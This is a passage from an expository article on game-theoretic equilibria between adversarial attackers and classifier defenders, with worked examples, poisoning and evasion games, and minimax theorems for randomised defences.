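Meunier and colleagues use a narrower version, in which the attacker's strategy must solve the max-min problem exactly and only the defender's may fall short of optimal by a small amount. This suits their game because an optimal attack always exists, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not.

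The transparency study also has an example of a pair that is approximately but not exactly in equilibrium. For the same attack method on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the percentages are these:

| Attacker's stand-in | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If both sides choose defended models, the attacker cannot gain by switching, but the defender can reduce the error from 36.41% to 34.84%. The pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium with γ = 1.57 percentage points. No cell of the table is an exact equilibrium. In the exact equilibrium, which is mixed, the defender uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time and the attacker uses an ordinary stand-in 5.28% of the time, giving an expected error of 36.07%. This is only 0.34 points below the error of the approximate pair, although the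 defender behaves quite differently. A small γ means that neither player could gain much by switching, but their strategies may still be far from any exact equilibrium.

### A three-point example

Meunier and colleagues have an example small enough to solve by hand. Inputs are points on a line. Half of them belong to class −1 and sit at 0. The other half belong to class +1, with a quarter of all inputs at −1 and a quarter at 1. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers:

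- f₁ answers +1 to the left of −1/2 and −1 to the right of it
- f₂ answers +1 to the right of 1/2 and −1 to the left of it

An input exactly on a boundary counts as an error. Without an attack, f₁ misclassifies only the inputs at 1, and f₂ misclassifies only those at −1, so both have a risk of 1/4.

The attacker can deal with class +1 in the same way whichever classifier it faces. It moves those inputs to 0, where both classifiers answer −1, and this alone makes the risk 1/2. The inputs of class −1 are harder. Moving them left to −1 fools f₁ but not f₂, and moving them right to 1 fools f₂ but not f₁. No position fools both, because f₁ errs on this class only at −1/2 or further left and f₂ only at 1/2 or further right. These are the resulting risks:

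| Classifier | Class −1 moved left | Class −1 moved right |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

This has the structure of matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Here the attacker wants its direction to match the classifier, and the defender wants a mismatch. No cell is an equilibrium, because the defender gains by switching classifier when the risk is 1, and the attacker gains by switching direction when it is 1/2.

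Attacks outside the table don't help the attacker. Any attack that does the most possible damage to f₁ must move class −1 to −1/2 or further left, where f₂ labels it correctly, and the same argument works with the classifiers swapped. With deterministic strategies, the risk is therefore 1 if the defender chooses first and 1/2 if the attacker does, a duality gap of 1/2.

Now let both sides toss coins. Suppose the defender uses f₁ with probability p and the attacker moves class −1 left with probability q. The direction matches the classifier with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the expected risk is

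1/2 + 1/2 · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If either p or q is 1/2, the bracket equals 1/2 whatever the other is. When both sides mix evenly, the risk is therefore 3/4 and neither side can change it alone, so the two even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. If the defender instead used f₁ 60% of the time, the risk against the evenly mixing attacker would still be 3/4, but an attacker who always moved class −1 left could raise it to 0.8.

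To verify a mixed equilibrium, it is enough to check that no player would do better by switching to a pure strategy, as Nash observed, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix. Because the payoff is an average, a player who mixes two or more pure strategies in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so every such equilibrium is weak.

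### A third classifier

The next calculation is an extension that is not in Meunier and colleagues' paper. It gives the defender a third classifier, f₃, which always outputs −1. This classifier labels every class −1 point correctly and every class +1 point incorrectly, wherever the attacker moves them, so its risk is always 1/2.

The two even mixtures are no longer an equilibrium, because the defender can do better by switching to f₃. Against an attacker who tosses a fair coin, f₁ and f₂ each have a risk of 3/4, while f₃ has a risk of 1/2. The attacker's side of the pair and the risks in the original table are unchanged, so the pair was an equilibrium before only because the defender had no better option.

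Many new equilibria appear. Every attack is a best response to f₃, because no attack affects its risk. f₃ and an attack therefore form an equilibrium whenever f₁ and f₂ both have a risk of at least 1/2 under the attack. Moving class +1 to 0 and class −1 to the left satisfies this, with risks of 1 and 1/2. Moving class −1 to the right instead also works, as does any mixture of these two attacks. So does moving class +1 to 0 and leaving class −1 where it is, which gives f₁ and f₂ a risk of 1/2 each. Doing nothing fails, because f₁ would then have a risk of only 1/4 and the defender would switch to it.

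The defender plays f₃ in all of these equilibria. If the defender gives f₁ or f₂ any probability, the attacker can push the risk above 1/2. Adding f₃ therefore lowers the value of the game from 3/4 to 1/2 and leaves the defender with no reason to randomise. f₃ is a poor classifier, since it misclassifies every input from class +1 and has a risk of 1/2 even without an attack, twice that of f₁. It is optimal here only because the game's payoff does not include performance on unaltered inputs.

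If the defender may use any classifier, f₃ and the attack that moves class −1 left are no longer an equilibrium. The attack leaves class −1 at −1 and class +1 at 0, so a classifier that outputs −1 to the left of −1/2 and +1 to the right separates them perfectly. The attack that gathers both classes at 0 remains an equilibrium with f₃ whatever classifiers the defender adds, because half the inputs at 0 belong to each class and every classifier is wrong at least half the time. A pair can therefore be an equilibrium when the defender has two classifiers but not when it has three, or when it has three but not when it has all of them.

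### What the definition leaves out

Researchers also have to decide which strategies to give the attacker, and this choice can greatly change the equilibrium error. According to the transparency study, earlier evaluations of attacks through stand-in models had used only ordinary stand-ins. If the attacker is limited to these but can choose among nine attack methods, the defender uses a defended model in equilibrium on CIFAR-10, and the error is 16.89%. If the attacker may also use a defended stand-in, the defender's strategy stays the same but the error rises to 29.47%. On ImageNet, the same change raises the equilibrium error by 4.22 percentage points. A defender who relied on the smaller game would compute its equilibrium correctly but underestimate the error that an attacker with a defended stand-in could cause.

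The payoffs may also be wrong. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, no attack and no defence is an equilibrium if an attack costs at least as much as its expected gain. Suppose an attack on an undefended network succeeds with probability 0.8, success is worth 1, and the defender puts the attacker's cost at 0.9. The expected gain is only 0.8, so leaving the network undefended looks safe. But if the true cost is 0.5, the attacker can expect to net 0.3 by attacking, so no attack and no defence is not an equilibrium.

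With language models, the score that both players compete over can be wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that their reward model scores unsafe answers −1 and safe answers at least 0, and prove that in equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least 0. This makes the answers safe only if the reward model scores unsafe answers correctly. If it mistakenly gives a harmful answer 0.4, that answer is consistent with the equilibrium. The attacker has no incentive to look for such mistakes, because its payoff comes from the same faulty score.

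Nash's definition considers changes by one player at a time, and he assumed that players act independently, without communicating or collaborating. An equilibrium may therefore leave both players worse off than some joint change would. This can happen in the vehicle game because it is not zero-sum. The defender loses the probability that an attack succeeds plus the cost of any defence, while the attacker gains that probability minus the cost of attacking. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 without a defence and 0.2 with one, attacking costs 0.5, and defending costs 0.3. In the only equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 0.5 and the defender defends with probability 0.5. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 and the defender's is −0.4.

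Both sides would do better if the defender never defended and the attacker attacked only a quarter of the time. The attacker would then get 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075 and the defender −0.25 × 0.8 = −0.2. But if the defender never defends, the attacker gains by attacking every time, and the two sides have no way to enforce a deal.

An equilibrium can also be bad for the defender. In the bell-curve example, the equilibrium error is nearly double the error without an attack, and in the extended three-point example, the defender ignores the input at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, no allowed classifier has a lower worst-case risk than the defender's equilibrium classifier, but that risk may still be far too high to use the classifier for anything important.

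Finally, the definition describes a pair of strategies but not how the players reach it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that predicting one of several equilibria requires some mechanism that leads all the players to expect the same one. Even where every equilibrium has the same classifier, the players may repeatedly fail to reach it. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, for example, a feature might average 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker moves the feature by only 0.01, so the two averages coincide and the defender gives the feature no weight.

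If the classifier uses the feature, the attacker will shift it by the full 0.02. This swaps the averages, so the defender's best response is to reverse the sign of the weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, and the weight reverses again. Balcan and colleagues prove that this alternation never stops if there are enough such features and the penalty on the weights is large enough.

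## Games with no deterministic equilibrium

The players in the linear game can keep reversing their choices forever even though a deterministic equilibrium exists. Other games, including some in which each side has only two choices, have no deterministic equilibrium.

### To attack or not, to defend or not

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* considers vehicles that jointly train a model to separate honest safety messages, which report things like position and speed, from falsified ones. An attacker who has compromised some of the vehicles takes honest messages from their training data and overwrites the most informative features with extreme values typical of falsified messages, but keeps the label "honest". The model learns to associate those values with honest messages and later accepts falsified messages that contain them. The defence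 searches the messages labelled honest for ones that look falsified, and relabels or deletes them.

Let r₀ be the probability that the attack succeeds without the defence and r₁ the lower probability that it succeeds with it. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −r₁ − c_D, r₁ − c_A | −c_D, 0 |
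| Don't defend | −r₀, r₀ − c_A | 0, 0 |

If the defender were instead credited with the reduction in the attack's success, both of its payoffs in the attack column would increase by r₀, and no best response would change.

Write Δ = r₀ − r₁ for the benefit of the defence against an attack. The equilibrium conditions are then:

- Defend and attack is an equilibrium if c_A ≤ r₁ and c_D ≤ Δ, so that the attack pays even against the defence and the defence is worth its cost.
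- Don't defend and attack is an equilibrium if c_A ≤ r₀ and c_D ≥ Δ.
- Don't defend and don't attack is an equilibrium if c_A ≥ r₀.
- Defend and don't attack is never an equilibrium if the defence costs anything, because the defender would save c_D by dropping it.

All of these fail when r₁ < c_A < r₀ and c_D < Δ. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the defender doesn't defend, and defending is worthwhile only if the attacker attacks.

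Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 0.6 undefended and 0.2 defended, defending costs 0.1 and attacking costs 0.3:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Don't defend | −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

If neither side acts, the attacker gains 0.3 by attacking. The defender then cuts its loss from 0.6 to 0.3 by defending. The attacker now loses 0.1 by attacking, so it stops. The defender then saves 0.1 by switching the defence off, which returns both players to where they started.

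The game does have a mixed equilibrium. If the attacker attacks with probability p, the defender expects −0.1 − 0.2p from defending and −0.6p from not defending. These are equal at p = 1/4. If the defender defends with probability q, an attack is worth 0.6 − 0.4q − 0.3, which is zero at q = 3/4. With these probabilities neither player can gain by changing alone. In general,

p = c_D / Δ and q = (r₀ − c_A) / Δ

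Each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's cost. Raising the cost of attacking from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the defence probability from 3/4 to 1/4 but leaves the attack probability at 1/4. Halving the cost of defending halves the attack probability and leaves the defence probability unchanged.

Other costs give other equilibria:

| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibria |
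|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Defend and attack |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Attack with probability 1/4, defend with probability 3/4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Neither attack nor defend |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Attack, and defend with any probability from 0 to 1 |

In the last row, the attacker gains by attacking whatever the defender does, and defending costs exactly as much as it saves. The defender loses 0.6 either way, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The attacker earns 0.5 in the equilibrium where the defender never defends and 0.1 in the one where the defender always does. If defending cost 0.39 or 0.41, there would be only one equilibrium.

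*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) also proves that its poisoning game has no pure equilibrium. The table shows that this is not true of data poisoning in general, because changing one cost can create or remove a pure equilibrium.

### An accurate model or a robust one

A defence can also make a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) cites a network whose accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.2% to 87.3% after adversarial training. In the paper's game, the owner of a classifier chooses between an accurate model and a robust one. The attacker controls a limited share of the inputs, r_max, and decides whether to alter them.

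Suppose the accurate model classifies 95% of unaltered images and 5% of altered images correctly, while the robust model manages 87% and 45%. If a share ρ of all images is altered, the robust model gains 0.40ρ on those images and loses 0.08(1 − ρ) on the rest. It is therefore the better choice if ρ is above 1/6. The general threshold is

Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accurate model's advantage on unaltered images and Δrob the robust model's advantage on altered ones.

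The attacker pays for every attempt, earns a reward if it succeeds and may pay a penalty if it fails. Attacking is worthwhile if the success rate exceeds

μ = (cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

In the example, attacks succeed 95% of the time against the accurate model and 55% of the time against the robust one. If μ lies between these rates and the attacker controls more than a sixth of the images, the players cycle as they do in the poisoning game. The attacker attacks the accurate model, the defender switches to the robust one, the attacker stops, and the defender switches back.

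With μ = 0.75 and r_max = 1/3, the defender uses each model half the time in equilibrium, so attacks succeed exactly 75% of the time. The attacker attacks with probability 1/2, so a sixth of all images are altered. Samsinger and colleagues prove that a mixed equilibrium of this kind is the only equilibrium. To see why, suppose there were another in which the defender used the accurate model less than half the time. Attacks would succeed less than 75% of the time, so the attacker would stop. Then the defender would use the accurate model all the time, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases work the same way.

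They doubt that such equilibria matter much in practice. Attacks take little effort and failed ones usually go unpunished, so μ is probably close to zero and the attacker attacks whenever it can. The defender then only has to compare r_max with the threshold, and the equilibrium is pure. They advise against defending a classifier if r_max is at or below the threshold, which they put at about 17% for one set of published CIFAR-10 results and 10% for another. They think the real share could be as low as 1%.

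This advice assumes that both models cost the same to run and that an error on an altered image is no worse than any other error. The second assumption is doubtful for many security applications. If errors on altered images are five times as bad, the threshold in the example falls from 16.7% to 3.8%.

Samsinger and colleagues also object that mixed equilibria are unstable, because a small change by one player gives the other a pure best response. In the equilibrium of the poisoning game, the defender defends 75% of the time and expects to lose 0.15. If it defends only 70% of the time, attacking becomes worth 0.02, and an attacker who notices will attack every time, raising the defender's expected loss to 0.39. If it defends 80% of the time, attacking loses 0.02, so the attacker stops and the defender loses only 0.08. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs would therefore do better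 to defend slightly too often than slightly too rarely.

### A theorem about the strip beside the boundary

With only two models to choose from, the defender cannot compromise between them. One might hope that a defender who can draw the decision boundary anywhere would find a stable position. Pinot and colleagues prove that this is not so in their penalised evasion game. Their theorem has four main premises:

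- There are two classes, 1 and −1, and the defender may use the sign of any continuous score function as its classifier.
- The data have full support, which means that each class has some probability of appearing in every region of the input space, however small.
- Both players are deterministic.
- The attacker pays a small price for altering inputs, either flat or proportional to the distance moved.

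The proof starts with any classifier and a best attack on it. The inputs that the classifier labels 1 and that lie within the perturbation budget of the boundary form a strip. The penalised attacker moves only inputs that it can get misclassified, so it moves every class 1 input out of this strip and none into it.

The strip also contains some inputs of class −1, because the data have full support. The classifier already gets these wrong, so the attacker does not move them. After the attack, every input left in the strip belongs to class −1, but the classifier labels the whole strip 1, so the defender can reduce its errors by relabelling the strip −1. The classifier is therefore not a best response to the best attack against it. Since this holds for every classifier with a boundary, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

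In the previous section's example, the two classes follow bell curves with averages at −1 and 1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. If the boundary is at 0 and the attacker faces a small penalty for distance, the best attack moves the correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of the boundary to 0, and the error is 30.9%. The strip from 0 to 0.5 now contains only class −1, so the defender's best response is to move the boundary to 0.5, which cuts the error under the same attack to 18.8%. But a new attack aimed at the new boundary raises the error to 32.9%, so the new classifier is easier to attack than the original.

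The proof has a small gap, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary and therefore no strip. Suppose emails have scores between 0 and 1, and 80% of them are legitimate and spread evenly over that range. The other 20% are spam, which is more common at high scores but never more than half as common as legitimate email. Without an attack, the filter with the fewest errors delivers everything. All the spam already gets through, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. This is a pure equilibrium, even though all four of the theorem's premises hold. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that each class is the more likely one for some inputs, which is true of most practical classification problems.

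### Which premises matter

The penalty for altering inputs matters most. Without it, the bell curves have the trivial equilibrium described earlier, in which the attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class and the boundary stays at 0. The class 1 inputs that started between 0.5 and 1 move into the strip from 0 to 0.5 and make up 19.1% of their class. The class −1 inputs in the strip make up only 15.0% of theirs, so the defender has no reason to relabel the strip. With any penalty, however small, the attacker would not move those class 1 inputs into the strip.

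Pinot and colleagues point out that an attacker who faces no penalty would alter every image that a self-driving car's camera might receive, even when the alteration could not work. Penalising the attacker is certainly more realistic. But the unpenalised game has a pure equilibrium for other data distributions as well as bell curves. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that one always exists with two classes, provided that inputs are lists of real numbers and the defender may assign labels to essentially any region. Such a defender can also reach some optimal classifiers that a defender limited to continuous score functions can only approach.

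Their analysis also gives a way to picture the attacker's strategy. As in the two-input example of García Trillos and colleagues, the attacker can pair inputs from different classes that are no more than twice the budget apart and bring each pair together at its midpoint. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible worst-case risk is

½ · (1 − D)

where D is the smallest share of each class that remains unpaired when the attacker pairs as many inputs as possible. For the bell curves, the attacker can pair 61.7% of each class, which gives the risk of 30.9% again. In more general spaces where every two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that the duality gap is still zero, but they guarantee only approximate equilibria.

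The two theorems conflict less than they seem to, because a small penalty for altering inputs rules out an exact equilibrium but leaves one that is nearly exact. Suppose the attacker on the bell curves incurs a penalty of λ times the fraction of inputs it alters. The best attack on the boundary at 0 alters only 15.0% of inputs and causes just as many errors as shifting all of them, so an attacker that shifts everything would gain about 0.85λ by switching to it. The defender would gain nothing by moving the boundary while the attacker shifts everything. With λ = 0.01, the trivial pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium from which neither side can gain more than 0.85 percentage points.

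Full support matters too, because a pure equilibrium can exist without it. An example in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) has data around the four corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. The sides are twice as long as the budget. If the attacker must keep every move strictly below the budget, infinitely many classifiers have an adversarial risk of zero. Suppose all the data sit exactly on the corners and the centre of the square is at the origin. One such classifier then outputs the sign of the product of the two coordinates. An attacker who is penalised for alterations does best to leave the data alone, and the defender cannot improve on zero errors, so these two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

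It is hard to say whether photographs have full support, since nobody knows how often a picture of a truck could pass for a picture of a cat. But the theorem rules out only exact equilibria. If a classifier makes one error in a thousand under the best attack against it, the defender can lower the error rate by at most one in a thousand by changing the labels the classifier assigns. The classifier and that attack are therefore close to an equilibrium, whether or not the data have full support.

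The proof also relies on the defender being able to relabel the strip without changing the classifier elsewhere. A defender with a smaller family of classifiers may not be able to do that, and the linear game of Balcan and colleagues does have a deterministic equilibrium. The restriction to two classes seems less important. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, note that much of the theory of randomised defences covers only two classes, but the strip argument appears to work for more. The attacker still empties the strip of the class that the classifier assigns to it, and the defender still gains by relabelling the strip as one of the remaining classes.

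### Is there a most robust deterministic classifier?

Pinot and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "no deterministic defense may be proof against every attack". This is correct if it means that no classifier is a best response to every attack. If one were, it would be a best response to the best attack on itself, so the two would form an equilibrium.

It would be wrong to conclude that no deterministic classifier has the lowest worst-case risk. An equilibrium requires more than that, because the defender's classifier must also be the best one against a particular attack that is itself a best response. The bell curves provide a counterexample. With a flat price λ for each altered input, the attacker's highest payoff against a classifier h is

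λ · R(h) + (1 − λ) · R_ε(h)

where R(h) is the risk without an attack and R_ε(h) is the worst-case risk when alterations are free. This is the formula from the section on best responses with its terms rearranged.

The boundary at 0 gives the lowest possible R(h), 15.9%. It also gives the lowest possible R_ε(h), 30.9%, because no classifier can do better when the attacker shifts every input by 0.5. It therefore minimises the weighted average for every λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the attacker's highest payoff against it is 27.9%, and it is at least as high against every other deterministic classifier. The defender therefore has a best deterministic choice, even though all the premises of the theorem hold and no pure equilibrium exists.

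For the game without a price, *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* proves that a classifier with the lowest worst-case risk exists. The equilibrium theorem of Pydi and Jog implies the same for their setting.

Pinot and colleagues argue that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because once the defender has trained against an attack, a different attack becomes optimal. That is a good reason not to train against one fixed attack, as moving the boundary from 0 to 0.5 showed. But a defender who recomputes the attack after every change to the classifier is looking for the lowest worst-case risk, and the theorem does not show that this search must fail.

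They also infer that the duality gap is always positive. The absence of an equilibrium is not enough to prove this, because a game can have a zero gap and still no equilibrium. The conclusion is correct for the bell curves, because any nearly optimal attack against the boundary at 0 has to empty most of the strip, and the defender can then always gain substantially by relabelling. However, the gap is small when λ is small, because it cannot exceed the 0.85λ that the attacker would gain by abandoning the trivial equilibrium.

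The best deterministic classifier need not be the best defence, because the defender could also choose between classifiers at random. In the penalised game, Pinot and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk than the deterministic classifier it starts from. Without the penalty, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as any given randomised one, although it may lie outside the family from which the defender drew the mixture.

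## Equilibria in randomised strategies

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. For zero-sum games, this already followed from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928.

### Why mixing closes the gap in finite games

Suppose a company has one spam filter that looks at words and another that looks at links, and a spammer has time to disguise only the words or only the links. These are the risks:

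| Filter | Spammer disguises words | Spammer disguises links |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Links | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With pure strategies, a defender who chooses first can limit the risk to 0.4, while a spammer who chooses first can guarantee a risk of only 0.2. The duality gap is 0.2, so there is no pure equilibrium.

If the defender uses the word filter with probability p, the risk is 0.2 + 0.3p when the spammer disguises words and 0.4 − 0.3p when it disguises links. The larger of these two risks is lowest at p = 1/3, where both equal 0.3. If the spammer chooses between the two disguises with equal probability, the risk is the average of the two expressions, which is 0.3 for every p. The defender can therefore guarantee a risk of at most 0.3 and the spammer a risk of at least 0.3, so these two randomised strategies form an equilibrium.

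The general argument is similar. Each attack gives a risk that is a linear function of the defender's probabilities, and the defender looks for the point where the highest of these functions is lowest. At that point, some weighted average of the functions that are highest there does not fall in any direction the defender can move, since otherwise the defender could do better. Those weights are the attacker's mixed strategy. The minimax theorem states that

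min over p of max over q of R(p, q) = max over q of min over p of R(p, q)

where p and q are probability distributions over the two finite lists of pure strategies.

### What goes wrong with infinitely many strategies

Some infinite games have no equilibrium, even in randomised strategies. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever distribution one player uses, an opponent who chooses second and knows that distribution can name a number so large that it almost always wins. The game therefore doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium with a small γ.

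The set of mixed strategies in this game is not compact. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Distributions over a finite list form a compact set, but distributions over all whole numbers do not, because a sequence of them can put its probability on ever larger numbers.

Pinot and colleagues could not apply the classical theorems to their game because neural networks have infinitely many possible weights and there are infinitely many rules for altering photographs. They left open whether the game has a mixed equilibrium. They note that earlier work, including Rota Bulò and colleagues' 2017 paper on randomised prediction games, had restricted the players enough for the classical theorems to apply.

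### Meunier's theorem

Meunier and colleagues solved the problem for an attacker with a budget and no penalty by redescribing the attacker's strategies as distributions of inputs and labels. Let P be the distribution of unaltered inputs and their labels. The attacker chooses a distribution Q that it can produce from P by moving each input by at most ε without changing its true label. It may choose at random where to move each input.

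The set of such distributions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The attacker can produce the average by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two attacks. The set of deterministic rules isn't convex, because if one rule moves an image to the left and another moves it to the right, no deterministic rule does each half the time.

The set is also compact. No input moves further than ε, so probability mass can't escape to infinity. Moves of exactly ε are allowed, so a limit of allowed moves is also allowed.

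Let μ be the defender's distribution over classifiers, and write R(μ, Q) for the expected loss when the classifier comes from μ and the input from Q. Theorem 1 of Meunier and colleagues makes the same assumptions about the loss as their result that an exact best attack exists. The loss must lie between 0 and some fixed number M, and for each classifier it must be upper semi-continuous in the input (never lower at a point than the values it approaches nearby). The theorem then states that for every data distribution and every budget,

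inf over μ of max over Q of R(μ, Q) = max over Q of inf over μ of R(μ, Q)

The duality gap is therefore zero. The theorem also requires closed balls in the input space to be compact, which is true when inputs are lists of numbers with the usual measures of distance. The 0/1 loss meets both assumptions for neural networks with continuous activation functions, if inputs on the boundary again count as errors.

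The proof works because R is linear in each player's strategy and general minimax theorems need only one of the two strategy sets to be compact. Upper semi-continuity ensures that when a sequence of attacks converges, the limiting attack does at least as much damage as the sequence approaches. The attacker's maximum therefore always exists, so the formula can use "max" for the attacker.

The defender's side has "inf" rather than "min" because the set of classifiers need not be compact. Suppose class −1 sits at −1, class +1 is equally common and spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender chooses a threshold t, answering −1 to the left of it and +1 at or to the right of it. With t = 0.1, the attacker can fool the defender on a tenth of class +1, so the risk is 5%. With t = 0.01, the risk is 0.5%. But at t = 0, the attacker can move all of class −1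 onto the boundary, and the risk jumps to 50%. The defender can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes but can't reach zero, even by mixing thresholds.

For this reason, the general result is an approximate equilibrium in Meunier and colleagues' narrower sense, in which the attacker plays optimally and the defender may fall short of optimal by at most δ. Such an equilibrium exists for every δ > 0. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss never jumps upwards when a sequence of classifiers reaches its limit. The 0/1 loss usually fails this condition when the classifiers form a continuous family, because an input can be classified correctly as the decision boundary approaches it and misclassified once the boundary reaches it. Both conditions hold for a finite set of classifiers, so the equilibrium is then exact.

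### Why the attacker has to randomise too

Some deterministic attack is always a best response to a fixed mixture of classifiers, but an equilibrium also requires the defender to have no better reply. In the spam example, when the defender uses the word filter a third of the time, the spammer gets 0.3 from either attack or any mixture of the two. If the spammer always disguises words, the defender can cut the risk to 0.2 by always using the link filter. If the spammer always disguises links, the defender can cut it to 0.1 by always using the word filter. The defender has no better reply only when the spammer chooses each attack with probability 1/2.

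Meunier and colleagues also show that when the attacker can randomise and chooses first, the highest loss it can guarantee is the same whether or not the defender can randomise, because a defender who already knows the attack gains nothing by randomising. A defender who randomises and chooses first can bring its worst-case loss arbitrarily close to that same value. The duality gap against a deterministic defender is therefore exactly the amount by which randomising can lower the defender's worst-case loss.

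### Two algorithms for finding the mixture

Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for choosing the probabilities a defender assigns to a fixed list of classifiers. The first repeatedly finds a best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's risk under that attack, and moves probability away from the classifiers with the highest risks.

If the defender in the spam example starts with both filters equally likely, the best attack is to disguise words, which gives the word filter a risk of 0.5 and the other filter a risk of 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm subtracts 0.25 and 0.1 from their probabilities, then adds 0.175 to each so that they sum to 1 again. The word filter's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.425, closer to the optimal 1/3.

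After T steps with L classifiers, the best mixture found so far has a worst-case risk within

2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the optimum, where δ bounds the error in the measured risks. With four classifiers, the 0/1 loss and 10,000 steps, the second term is 0.04. The guarantee depends on finding a nearly best attack at every step, the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier.

The second algorithm avoids that search. It samples m possible alterations of each input and replaces the highest loss among them with a soft maximum:

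α · log( average over the m samples of exp(loss / α) )

If two alterations succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, the soft maximum is 0.54 when α = 0.1 and 0.59 when α = 0.01. The soft maximum is a smooth function that standard methods can minimise quickly. A smaller α makes the approximation more accurate but increases the factor exp(M/α) in the bound on the sampling error. This factor is already about 22,000 when M = 1 and α = 0.1.

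They tested both algorithms with ten randomly generated linear classifiers on points in a plane, where one class lay in the middle and the other formed a cluster on each side. The best mixture had a lower worst-case risk than the best single classifier whenever the budget exceeded 2.

### When a mixture beats its members

The minimax theorem does not tell the defender how much mixing helps, or whether it helps at all. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues answered this in 2023 with an exact formula. For each input, take the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool if it knew which one it faced. Subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that it can fool with a single change. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the coin game. Then

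worst-case risk of the mixture = average worst-case risk of its members − average matching penny gap

A mixture therefore beats the best single classifier in the family exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best classifier's risk. In one of their examples, which has four inputs, no linear classifier has a worst-case risk below 1/3. Two classifiers reach 1/3, and an even mixture of them has an average gap of 1/12, which lowers the risk to 1/4.

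One extreme example has a single input and all the linear classifiers whose boundaries just touch the ball of radius ε around it. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input to the point where its boundary touches the ball, but no move fools two at once. Each classifier alone therefore has a worst-case risk of 1, while a mixture spread over all directions has a worst-case risk of 0. Mixing doesn't help when the boundaries run parallel to each other, as with different thresholds on the same spam score, because a change that fools the hardest classifier to fool also fools the others.

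The formula also shows why, with two classes, a defender who may use any classifier does not need to mix. Let h(x) be the probability that a mixture answers class 1 on input x. The defender could get the same probabilities by drawing a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering class 1 whenever h(x) exceeds α. Each α gives a deterministic classifier. For an input of class 1, the attacker does the most damage to all of these classifiers by moving the input to where h is lowest, so there is no matching penny gap between them. The mixture's risk is therefore the average of their risks, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

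For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, each of these deterministic classifiers is a weighted vote among the members. In the three-point example, the even mixture yields two such classifiers, with risks of 1 and 1/2. The one with risk 1/2 is f₃, which always answers −1.

### The attacker's price and the case for mixing

This is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better, because their attacker incurs a penalty λ for altering an input. They start with a classifier h₁, add the defender's best response h₂ to the best attack on h₁, and use h₁ with a probability α that is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An alteration that fools only h₂ then succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker doesn't make it. An alteration that fools only h₁ now succeeds with probability α instead of always.

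In the bell-curve example with a budget of 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the attacker's highest payoff against h₁, whose boundary is at 0, is 27.9%. It falls to 24.2% if the defender uses h₁ 85% of the time and otherwise uses h₂, which reverses h₁'s labels within 0.5 of the boundary. This gain depends entirely on the attacker's penalty for alterations. With λ = 0, the attacker can exploit h₂ as well, and the mixture has a worst-case risk of 31.5%, slightly higher than the 30.9% of h₁ alone.

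### Three or more classes

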